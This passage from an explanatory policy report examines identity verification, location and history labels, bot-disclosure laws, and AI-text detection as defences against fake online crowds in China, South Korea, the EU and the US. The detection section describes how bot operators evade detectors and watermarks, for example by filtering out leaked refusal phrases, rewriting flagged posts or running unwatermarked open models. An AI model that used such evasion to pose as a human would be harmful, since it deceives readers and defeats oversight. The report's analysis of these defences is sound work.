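The authorities also suppressed criticism of the draft rules. Weibo suspended the account of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who had argued that the rules' real purpose was to control people's behaviour online. It also permanently suspended a philosophy professor's account and blocked searches for the service's name. Censors evidently did not need the new identity for any of this, but it would mainly help them act faster and across platforms.

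### The distributed identity rules

On 13 November 2026 the internet regulator and ten other bodies issued rules for another identity system. The rules, *分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定* (2026), take effect on 1 March 2027. A "distributed digital identity" consists of a permanent identifier, cryptographic keys that the user holds, and digital versions of documents such as diplomas. Users can use the keys to prove that a document is theirs and, in principle, to reveal one fact from it without showing the rest. Organisations check the proof against a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter.

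An operator authorised by China's internet regulator will run the blockchain for the country's digital identity system, and every participating institution must use the authorised service. The police will verify individuals through the national network identity service or other channels, and the verifying bodies must keep complete records for inspection. In many other countries, such systems are meant to avoid depending on a central authority.

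The final version ties the new identity to the national service, which the June draft (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026) did not mention. It also adds a rule barring companies that provide these identities from linking a user's identifier to her other account data unless they need to and she agrees, and from using her verification history for profiling or marketing. As with the national service, the new rule mostly protects users' privacy from companies.

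Use is voluntary, but the rules encourage links with tax, transport, customs, the digital currency and platform logins. CHRD's *China* (2026) warns that these links could make it far easier for the authorities to connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. How much easier will depend on how many of the links agencies and companies build.

The rules also encourage using these identities for AI agents. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that a national standard from June already provides for agents to have such cards. The cards may help businesses whose agents deal with one another, but someone running bots that pose as residents has no reason to register them as software.

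### Paid posters with verified accounts

Chinese internet users call paid posters the "water army" because they flood discussions. The trade is older than the national real-name rules. *Battling the Internet Water Army*, a 2013 paper by Cheng Chen and colleagues, describes companies with separate teams for writing posts, training posters and supplying them with accounts. One of the researchers had worked undercover as a paid poster.

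A case from Jinzhong, in Shanxi province, shows how the trade has adapted. In April 2026 the electronics company Xiaomi complained to the police about batches of negative articles that appeared to be copied or rewritten with AI. According to Phoenix Technology's *山西晋中网安破获新型网络水军案* (2026), the police traced the articles to three people who had been in business since July 2024. They had registered more than 90 small businesses under their own and other people's names, used these to set up more than 50 content agencies, and bought real-name accounts to post through them. They used AI to write false stories about companies and events in the news, and collected the platform's payments for traffic.

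The accounts cost 20 to 50 yuan each, about $3 to $7. Police linked more than 9,000 accounts to the group and confirmed that over 7,800 of them had passed real-name verification. The accounts earned 1.6 million yuan, about $235,000, and the three kept around 500,000 yuan of it.

Verification had not established who wrote the posts. The ministry acknowledges in its anniversary review that some accounts have a real name but not the real person behind them. Each account's registration would have led the police to whoever had sold it, which may be why they also examined more than 50,000 financial transactions. Prosecutors then charged the three with violating citizens' personal information because they had traded in other people's accounts.

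National figures suggest that Jinzhong was not an isolated case. The ministry reported more than 190 cases against paid posters by mid-September 2026 and more than 11,000 cases involving online rumours, some of them AI-generated. The figures show that a market in verified accounts has survived more than a decade of identity checks, but because they measure police work, they cannot show whether manipulation is more or less common than it would be without those checks.

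To counter the trade in verified accounts, China's draft cybercrime law would require platforms to verify users again when an account behaves abnormally, and would let the police fine or briefly detain people who lend their accounts. Repeated checks should hurt the trade more than a single check at registration, because the buyer would need the seller's face or phone each time. They would also give the police more occasions to demand identification from genuine critics. China also requires labels on AI-generated content and makes AI companies register their users, but neither rule does much about models that operators run on their own computers.

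### Fraud and manipulation

Officials defend identity checks largely as a way to fight fraud, and the checks probably work better against fraud than against manipulation. A fraudster has to collect money and his victim has a reason to complain, so police can try to trace him through registered phones and bank accounts. Even so, Chinese prosecutors charged more than 34,000 people with telecom and online fraud in the first ten months of 2023, nearly 52% more than a year earlier, as Gong and Qu report. Part of that rise may reflect a police campaign. But the data that platforms collected under the real-name rules could also leak and help fraudsters make their stories convincing, so reducing the amount of data platforms hold is a sensible aim.

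Manipulation often has no obvious victim, and the people it deceives often pay nothing. The Jinzhong group was unusually exposed because it earned money from the platform and attacked a large company that went to the police, yet it operated for almost two years. A political operator who paid for accounts from abroad and wanted no revenue would have left less evidence to trace.

China's identity checks presumably hinder some foreign campaigns by making Chinese accounts harder to get in bulk. But nobody can say how much of the protection comes from these checks, because China also blocks most large foreign platforms and censors domestic ones.

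### What happened to ordinary critics

King-wa Fu, Chung-hong Chan and Michael Chau of the University of Hong Kong examined Weibo around March 2012, when Beijing's microblog companies faced a deadline to verify their users. In a 2013 article in *IEEE Internet Computing*, they concluded that the policy might have stopped some people from writing about social and political subjects. Their caution is justified because the deadline fell in the same week that the Communist Party removed the politician Bo Xilai from his post in Chongqing, and censorship was unusually heavy that spring. Weibo's owner also told investors in April that it had not managed to verify everyone. Because the study covers a well-publicised, partly enforced rule, it may understate the effect of today's system.

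Prosecutions for online speech are easy to find, but it is harder to determine how much registration contributed to them. In February 2021 the blogger Qiu Ziming questioned the official account of Chinese soldiers' deaths in a border clash with India. Police in Nanjing detained him within about a day, and a court sentenced him to eight months in prison. He had 2.5 million followers and had worked as a journalist, so the police could probably have found him without any register.

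Registration matters more for people who are not well known. After the November 2022 protests against Covid-19 restrictions, a protester in Beijing told CNN that the police had called because a mobile phone signal had placed the protester near the demonstration. Police can match a signal to a person much more easily when every phone number is registered under a name.

In May 2026 a village Communist Party secretary in Hunan wept during an interview about severe floods, and some viewers mocked her for wearing jewellery. The ministry calls this online violence and reports that police in Hunan, Inner Mongolia, Hebei and elsewhere handled 15 cases and imposed administrative penalties. She may well have suffered from the abuse, and traceable accounts let police act against people in several provinces. But she was a local official, and the ministry's account does not quote the posts, so outsiders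 cannot judge how many were abusive and how many merely rude. The same police would have to decide which of these Lamplighter's accusation against the mayor was.

### When the state runs the fake crowd

Identity checks cannot stop a government that controls them from disguising its own posts. In a 2017 *American Political Science Review* paper, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied leaked 2013 and 2014 emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained 43,757 posts that people had written for the government while posing as ordinary citizens. Almost all the writers the researchers could identify worked for government agencies.

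About 80% of these commenters' posts were cheerleading, such as praise for the country or for revolutionary martyrs. Almost none engaged in argument, though many observers had assumed that the commenters argued with the government's critics. The posts tended to come in bursts when the authorities feared unrest. The researchers concluded that the aim was to change the subject, much as Storm-1516 does with its stories about Zelenskyy. They estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million posts a year. They extrapolated that figure from one district to the whole country, so it is much less certain than the finding about the posts' content.

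Paid commenting continued after the Cybersecurity Law took effect. In 2020 *The New York Times* and ProPublica published leaked guidelines for commenters in a district of Guangzhou, who could earn $25 for an original post of more than 400 characters and one cent for each repost. Like the South Korean intelligence agency's recruits, each commenter could have been a real person with a properly registered identity.

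Abroad, the identity rules do not apply at all, so they were no obstacle to Sneer Review or the data centre campaign.

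## Showing an account's location or history instead of a name

A Chinese operator who poses as an American on X never has to pass a Chinese identity check, but X can see which country the account connects from. Since November 2025, X has shown that country to anyone who opens the account's profile. Weibo has labelled its users' locations since 2022, and the South Korean portal Naver has published commenters' past comments since 2020. All three platforms use partial disclosure, publishing one fact that might contradict a false persona while withholding the person's name. The platform's own government could usually demand that fact already, but publishing it also reveals it to other users and to foreign governments that the platform might have refused.

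### How a platform infers location

Every device that connects to a platform reveals an internet address. Providers hold these addresses in blocks, and databases record roughly where each block is used, so a platform can look up an address's country and often its province. Weibo labels each comment with the location of the address it came from. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) reports that X combines an account's addresses over time, so a short trip abroad should not change its label.

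The lookup locates the connection, which may be far from the person. A virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the platform sees the server's address instead of the user's. Some internet providers also route traffic through intermediaries without the customer doing anything, according to Broadband Breakfast's *X's New Feature Raises Questions About Foreign Origins of U.S. Political Accounts*. Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025) reports that X appears to keep a list of such addresses and warns readers when an account uses one. Readers can't tell from the warning whether the user is a foreign operator or a dissident hiding from the police.

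### What happened when Weibo labelled everyone

At 11:44 on 28 April 2022, Weibo announced that it would label every post and comment with the user's province, or country if the user was abroad. The labels appeared sixteen minutes later, and users could not turn them off. Officials had presented such labels as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference.

*User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses data from 165 prominent government and media accounts that the researchers were already monitoring for another project. Their system recorded each new post and its first page of up to 20 comments about every five minutes for a day, then once a day for ten days, so it caught many comments before censors could delete them. For about twelve hours, Weibo also mistakenly showed locations on older comments, which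 let the researchers see where people had been writing from before Weibo began showing locations.

They used an interrupted time series, comparing the trends before and after the change, as Penney did with Wikipedia traffic. Users had sixteen minutes' notice, so they had almost no time to change their behaviour in advance.

| Who commented, and on what | Comments per post before | Comments per post after |
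|---|---|---|
| Overseas users, on international posts | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Users from other provinces, on local posts | 6.10 | 0.42 |
| Users from the same province, on local posts | 1.85 | 0.15 |

Overseas users briefly commented more on international posts, perhaps in defiance, and then returned to their earlier level. Their comments on all other posts taken together did not change. However, in the supplementary results, overseas comments on posts about particular Chinese provinces fell by about 0.07 per post. The average was only 0.13, so the labels may have discouraged some overseas users from joining local discussions.

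Many overseas commenters are presumably students or emigrants who never claimed to be in China, so a location label contradicts nothing they have said. The overseas total could have stayed level even if the few who pretended to be in China had left.

Criticism fell most among people in China who commented on provinces other than their own, a group that had previously written a disproportionate share of it. This matters because local officials will usually find it harder to punish a critic in another province than one who lives nearby.

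#### Other users or the state

Yang and Xu mainly blame hostility from other users. Regional insults in replies rose sharply, almost entirely between people from different provinces. In one exchange, a user in Fujian responded to news of the northeast's shrinking population with a remark about its "mafia". Others, who knew the user's province only from the location label, answered with remarks about fraud in Fujian.

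Yang and Xu reason that if people had mainly feared the state, they would have been most careful about their own province, where officials could most easily reach them. But locals soon started commenting again, and people kept commenting on national and international subjects. The Chinese authorities could also already trace most accounts through registered phone numbers, so the labels gave them no new information, which supports the argument. Still, the initial drop was about as large in proportion among locals (92%) as among outsiders (93%), so the argument depends heavily on who started commenting again.

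It is unclear how long the outsiders stayed away. The researchers report that outsiders' comments remained low in number in the following days, but local posts averaged 5.57 comments from other provinces over the whole three weeks. That average is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall to 0.42, so at least some of the outsiders probably returned.

The result is also weaker when the comparison covers only eight hours on each side of noon. In that window, comments on local posts fell by less than one per post, which could be due to chance. A post published at ten that morning would have received many of its comments after noon, which makes such a narrow comparison less clear. Wider windows all show a clear fall, but its exact size is less certain.

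### Where the criticism went

Critics might expect officials to read comments under government and media accounts. *Location, Location, Reaction* (Li, Xu and Guo, 2026) compared these accounts with other parts of Weibo, using more than 160,000 comments from before and after IP disclosure became mandatory. Negative comments became less common under government accounts but more common under non-government ones, particularly when users reposted something. The University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism* describes this as criticism moving into less monitored spaces.

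Hostility from other users does not easily explain this finding. People can insult each other's provinces under any account, so hostility alone should have discouraged critics everywhere. Caution around officials explains the difference better. But Li and colleagues measured negative sentiment, which would include an insult aimed at Fujian. Part of the increase under non-government accounts may be the regional quarrelling that Yang and Xu found, rather than criticism that had moved from elsewhere.

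Guo, Li and Yang (2023), in *Civilizing social media*, searched 162,887 comments on Covid-19 news for 96 abusive terms about places and their supposed political loyalties. The odds that a comment contained one rose by about a third when location labels appeared, but such comments remained rare, with their estimated share rising from 0.35% to 0.46%. The worst abuse was between people in China and people overseas. Chuai and colleagues summarise other experiments that found less cyberbullying on three Chinese platforms when users could see each other's locations. Labels may restrain personal abuse while encouraging abuse about where people live.

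### X's country labels

X's "About this account" page shows the country or region where an account appears to be based, how often it has changed its username and, for some accounts, which country's app store it uses. Users soon found right-leaning American political accounts that the page listed as based abroad. Fortune (2025) reported no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

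Darren Linvill, a researcher who studied Storm-1516, checked accounts that appeared to belong to British citizens discussing Scottish independence. He and his colleagues had long suspected that the Iranian government controlled the accounts. Huo (2025) reported for NPR that one now carried the label "Connected via Iran Android App". The label was useful here because Linvill already had other reasons for suspicion.

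Location labels can easily mislead readers. X placed the American author and YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. It also showed where each account had been created, but removed this soon after launch, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted that the information was not fully reliable for old accounts, according to Axios (2025). Social Media Today reported that X had used an outdated process to estimate locations. Bier promised 99.99% accuracy after an update, but outsiders could not check that figure. People also spread a false claim that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel. The department replied that screenshots are easy to forge, which is a problem for any label that people mostly see secondhand.

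The labels can also endanger genuine users. Human Rights Watch warned in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) of privacy violations and transnational repression, in which governments pursue their critics abroad. A country label would do little harm to Lamplighter, since everyone in her town has the same one. But a repressive government could learn from it that a pseudonymous critic is still within its reach, or that she lives in a small country with few other exiles. X lets users show a broader region, such as South Asia, which lowers this risk but makes the label less informative. Before X introduced the labels, its *How to change your country settings* described an account's country setting as "non-public information".

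#### Who changed their behaviour

Chuai and colleagues measured the effect on accounts whose claimed locations the labels contradicted. They used profiles collected before the launch, so nobody in the sample could have changed their claimed location in response. They compared 4,100 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and showed an interest in its politics, but that X placed elsewhere, with 4,100 similar accounts whose claims matched their labels. The comparison ran from seven weeks before the launch to fourteen weeks after it.

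The mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the others, so the label discouraged some operators. It did little to warn their audience, though. The average number of reposts and replies per post did not measurably change, probably because X puts the label on the profile page and few people open a stranger's profile before replying.

Activity fell by 29.2% among accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% among those in Asia, but hardly at all among those in Europe. This supports the view that most of the drop came from deliberate impostors, since an American account in Europe more often belongs to someone who has moved. Activity also fell more among accounts that had posted more about cryptocurrency or posted more scams. The mismatched accounts had no distinctive political leaning as a group, and Chuai and colleagues conclude that they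 look at least as much like cross-border fraud as like foreign political influence.

Only one of the 4,100 mismatched accounts had a Russian label. Russia blocks X, so people there generally need a VPN to use it, and X may then show the location of the VPN's server instead of theirs. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the labels affect Russian operators, whom American officials considered the most aggressive in the 2026 midterms.

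Some accounts may also have gone quiet because X acted against them. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 3.0% of the mismatched accounts and 0.3% of the others, but they judged these numbers too small to affect the result much. An operator who abandons an exposed account can also open another that claims no location, so impostor activity across X may have fallen by less than 13%.

### A pseudonym with a record

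Naver shows a commenter's history rather than their location. Since 19 March 2020, readers have been able to click on a commenter's partly hidden username to see that person's comments on news stories, with totals for comments and likes. Users could previously keep this list private. It omits deleted comments, according to Lee, in *Naver to Fully Disclose News Comment History Starting from the 19th*.

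Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, tested the change with a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at the date a rule takes effect. Malicious comments fell, as did comments that users later deleted. The total number of comments also fell, which the researchers regard as a side effect. Showing comment histories may have made people think before posting, but it evidently also discouraged some harmless comments.

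Naver's own figures look better. Asia Economy's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* reported that between the start of 2020 and June, rule-breaking comments fell 63%, while total comments fell only 0.7% and the number of commenters rose 8%. During those months, the pandemic also transformed the news and Naver introduced other measures against abuse. The figures do not necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, since comments could have dropped in March and recovered by June.

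Two other studies suggest that tone improved modestly. Kang, Kuo and Grossklags (2022), in *Closing Pandora's Box on Naver*, found less interaction after the 2020 measures but a smaller share of negative comments. *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments* (2021) compared Naver with its rival Daum and found that Naver's comments became longer and more positive, but no better in quality.

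These studies measured how politely people commented, and none tested whether readers used the histories to spot false personas. The histories also leave out how people vote on other people's comments. *Identifying and Quantifying Coordinated Manipulation of Upvotes and Downvotes in Naver News* (Jeong, Kang and Moon, 2020) examined six years of Naver comments and found more than ten thousand threads where coordinated voting was likely. Druking's group relied mainly on such votes, so public histories would have revealed little of its work.

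In October 2025, Naver went further with a plan to hide comments on political articles by default and sort them by time to counter manipulation, according to Asia Economy's *Naver to Introduce "Malicious Comment Index"*. Since April 2026, it has closed the comments on any article where its AI system detects too many malicious ones.

A public history also makes it easier for the mayor to work out who Lamplighter is, because it gathers everything she has written under one nickname on a single page. She can delete old comments or use separate accounts, but only if she anticipates the danger.

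### Which false personas the labels expose

| False persona | Location label | Comment history |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner posing as a local on an ordinary connection | Exposes it to readers who look | Helps if older comments contradict the persona |
| A foreigner using a rented local connection | Misses it | Helps if older comments contradict the persona |
| One resident running many invented neighbours | Misses it | May show that the accounts are new or always comment on the same stories |
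| An account bought from its real owner | Exposes it if the new owner connects from elsewhere | May show a sudden change of subject or style |
| An AI persona with a long, ordinary past | Exposes it only if the connection is in the wrong place | Misses it |

Location labels work best against operators who did not expect them. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech told Broadband Breakfast that X's labels were probably most useful when they first appeared, because bad actors would adapt. An operator can rent access to home internet connections in the target country, which are harder to recognise than a commercial VPN. Labels also don't help against domestic deception. The accounts of the propaganda workers in Zhanggong who posed as ordinary citizens would have shown the correct province, as would those of the mayor's allies.

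A convincing history is harder to produce at short notice. The platform records when each comment appeared, so an operator must start posting months before the paving contract becomes news or buy accounts that already have a history. Large operators may keep such accounts in reserve, as the Chinese bot farm that X found in August 2026 may have done.

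## Laws that require bots to disclose themselves

Readers can't tell from a location label or a comment history whether a person or a program is writing. Bot disclosure laws require someone to inform them. These laws burden Lamplighter less than a real-name law does, because someone who writes her own posts has nothing to declare. But they mostly rely on operators to admit that their accounts are automated, and a covert campaign fails if its operator admits this.

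### What the laws require

California's 2018 bot law took effect in July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity does not come from a person, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity, but only if the operator also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

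Two hundred bots praising the paving contract would probably escape this law. The contract is not on a ballot, and the operator could argue that the bots' claims about the price of asphalt were true even though the residents were fake. The law also exempts platforms and sets no penalty of its own. To enforce it, the state would have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. There is no widely known case of the state doing this against a political operator.

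A 2025 bill would have gone further than the 2018 law. It would have required any bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human to identify itself in its first message and answer truthfully when asked, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). Prosecutors would no longer have had to prove an intent to deceive, and could have sought civil penalties. But the bill covered only bots that communicate autonomously, so it might not have applied to an operator who approved each post. A committee shelved the bill in August 2025, leaving the 2018 wording in place, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

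Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The main duty falls on providers, the people or companies that develop a system and release it or put it to use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, apply this requirement to bots on social networks and add that AI agents must disclose whom they are acting for. If a paving company used an agent to post praise and complied, residents would learn that the company was behind it, which would be more useful to them than knowing that software wrote it.

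But an operator who builds his own bot from a freely available model may count as its provider, so the law would depend on him to disclose his own bot. The duty also does not cover AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent, so it might not have applied to the Zurich researchers, who said that a person had checked each of their Reddit comments.

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A 2026 European Union amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision. Text needs no label if a competent person has checked its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.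 The guidelines say that the public should be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

Purely personal use is exempt from these labels, so Lamplighter could use AI for her posts without saying so. If she earned a regular income from them, she would count as a professional and would have to label AI-written text or have someone take public responsibility for it. heise online's *AI Transparency* reports that a draft from May would have required labels on private posts that could influence political opinion. The final guidelines exempt even deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. The exemption spares ordinary citizens a legal duty they might not know about, but it also covers the mayor's most committed supporters when they post about politics in a personal capacity.

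China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover all kinds of AI-generated content, including text. AI companies must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms check for the hidden label and mark the content as confirmed AI if they find it. If they don't, they mark it as possible AI when the user has declared it, or as suspected AI when they find other evidence, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. An AI company may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but it must record who asked and keep that record for at least six months, so even unlabelled text can be traced to a person.

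The newer American state laws mostly protect consumers and people who talk to AI companions:

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | The person using the bot | When deceiving someone to make a sale or influence a vote | None of its own |
| EU, August 2026 | Providers, and professional users for some content | At the first interaction or exposure | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
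| China, September 2025 | AI companies, platforms and users | When they generate or publish AI content | Set by other laws |
| Utah, amended May 2025 | Businesses using AI with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks, or unprompted in some high-risk professional services | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine, September 2025 | Businesses using chatbots | When a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human | Set by the state's unfair trade practices law |
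| New York, November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start of a conversation and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |

None of these three newer state laws would reach an unpaid sockpuppet arguing about the mayor.

Chinese authorities have enforced their rules the most. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) lists an earlier operation against 13,421 accounts over false information without AI labels. In a later campaign against AI misuse, authorities removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That campaign also covered impersonation, vulgar content and harm to children, so its totals don't show how often authorities punished missing labels. The European duties are only four months old, too new to judge how authorities will enforce them.

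### Why disclosure depends on detection

A bank will label its customer service bot because it has a reputation to protect and assets that can be seized, but someone running two hundred bots that pose as residents will not. Someone still has to find those unlabeled bots. In considering voice scams, the California committee wrote that bad actors "likely would not disclose that they are a bot", but it hoped that honest labels would teach people to be more alert.

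Suppose 20,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are bots, and its detector catches 95% of bots but wrongly flags 2% of people. The detector flags 19,000 bots and 19,600 of the 980,000 people. If the platform labels every flagged account as a bot, slightly more than half of the labels are false, and 1,000 bots remain unlabeled.

The result depends heavily on how common bots are:

| Bots among all accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
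|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 19,960 | 9% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 19,600 | 49% |
| 25% | 237,500 | 15,000 | 94% |

Nobody knows which row of the table describes a given platform. The California committee cites Meta's estimate that about 3% of accounts were fake in late 2024 and estimates for Twitter in 2022 ranging from 25% to 68%.

For 95% of the flags in the middle row to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of people. A second check with the same error rates could help. If the two checks made mistakes independently, both would flag 18,050 bots and only 392 people. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because if a person's stiff English triggers one detector, it will probably trigger another.

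### How well detectors work

One way to detect bots is to look for AI-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well any such detector can perform. Let *TV* measure how much the patterns of machine and human writing differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The detector's score is the chance that it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best possible score is:

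0.5 + *TV* − *TV*²/2

If *TV*, the total variation distance between human and AI text, is 0.5, no detector can score above 0.875. If better models bring *TV* down to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.595, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences add up over many samples. A detector that can't classify a single comment may therefore be able to identify a bot account from two hundred comments, provided that the same model wrote them all in much the same way.

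Watermarks are meant to make machine text easier to distinguish from human text. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 method, the software uses each token (a word or part of a word) to divide the possible next tokens at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the model more likely to choose green ones. A detector then uses the same rule to count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 would be green on average, and the chance of finding at least 150 is far below one in a billion. In a 32-token comment, the average would be 16, and about one human comment in 290 would reach 24, the same 75% share, by chance. If the detector flagged every comment with that share, a platform with a million human comments of this length a day would get about 3,500 false alarms daily.

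The European scheme is weak on short text. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to mark AI content, but the code exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, from watermarking, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). Most replies in an online argument about, for example, a paving contract are shorter than that. A bot operator running an open model on his own computer can also leave out the watermark.

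China's rules on labeling AI-generated content do not make detection mandatory, and combine users' declarations with identification by platforms, according to an official quoted in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Platforms can easily read metadata, but it disappears when someone copies the text into a new post.

#### Who gets flagged by mistake

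Early AI-text detectors misclassified the work of non-native English writers far more often than that of native speakers. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors classified 61% of them as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the test essays, the detectors flagged only about 12% of them.

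Newer detectors can be far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested several on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI-written counterparts. The best commercial product, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on passages of under 50 words and on text that other software had disguised. This is good evidence that AI writing can be detected, although operators can test their posts with the same product and rewrite any it flags. Even a 0.5% error rate would still wrongly flag 4,900 of the 980,000 people in the example.

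A detector of AI text can't tell whether an account is run by a bot. It will flag a real resident who had a chatbot tidy up her complaint and miss an account that only casts votes, as Druking's accounts mostly did.

Detectors that examine a whole account can also fail. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post with ChatGPT, because some had accidentally published the model's refusals, including phrases such as "as an AI language model". More careful operators would have filtered these out. Neither a leading bot detector nor the AI-text detectors of the time could reliably separate the accounts from real people. Platforms can make evasion harder by also looking for groups of accounts that act together.

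### What a label does to readers

Even if the law got AI messages labeled, the labels might not make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. More than nine in ten of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. The voters whom Lin and colleagues' chatbots persuaded also knew that they were talking to an AI.

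Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling headlines false. Many participants assumed that an AI had done all the work, and they were less sceptical when the researchers explained that it had only helped. A law that requires the same label for AI-written and AI-assisted posts could therefore lead readers to distrust accurate ones.

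Disclosure seems to matter more when people are talking to a bot and deciding whether to deal with it. In a 2019 *Marketing Science* paper, Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which a financial company telephoned more than 6,200 customers with loan offers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as skilled staff, but announcing the bot at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers hung up sooner and thought the bot less knowledgeable. People had less practice with chatbots then, and taking out a loan isn't the same as changing a political opinion. Still, the result shows that an operator could lose a lot by complying with a disclosure law.

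None of these experiments tested a crowd of accounts labelled as bots. An argument can be just as good when software writes it, which may explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that labels didn't reduce persuasion. But a fake crowd works partly through its apparent size, and readers would have little reason to count accounts they knew were bots. Labels may therefore do more against false consensus than against persuasion, though researchers have yet to show this.

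#### When only some content carries a label

Partial labelling can make unlabelled content look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people whether they would share news headlines. Without any warnings, people were willing to share about 30% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share only 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without a warning. Some participants apparently assumed that fact-checkers had approved anything without a warning.

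Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues found something similar for AI labels in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), a study of more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. As intended, labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images, but they also made people less likely to believe true ones. People also found false claims that came with genuine, unlabelled photographs more credible when other images carried labels.

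Both studies concern headlines or images, so the effect on accounts is uncertain. If it carries over, a law that leads honest bots to be labelled but misses covert ones could help the covert ones pass as human. Residents used to seeing "AI" beside the water company's assistant might assume that an unlabelled bot posing as a shopkeeper is a real person.

### Free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposed AB 410, arguing that requiring every chatbot to disclose itself serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. A bot may deliver words that a person chose, and the Constitution restricts the government's power to make people add a message to their own speech. The Supreme Court relied on a similar principle when it protected McIntyre's unsigned leaflets.

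The California committee answered that a bot can still post any content as long as it is disclosed as a bot. It also argued that a person's constitutional claim weakens as the software acts more independently. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 case about platforms that technology may "attenuate" the link between a machine's decisions and a human's right to speak. But the committee conceded that someone can shape a model's output so closely that it expresses that person's own views. In such cases, judges would have to decide how much human involvement is enough for constitutional protection.

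A federal court has already rejected one badly designed label. A 2024 California law restricted deceptive AI content about elections and allowed parody only with a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The required text would have filled the whole screen in his video. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down the following year. A small "automated account" badge would be much easier to defend, especially if the law applied only to accounts that run without human review.

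#### Proving that one is human

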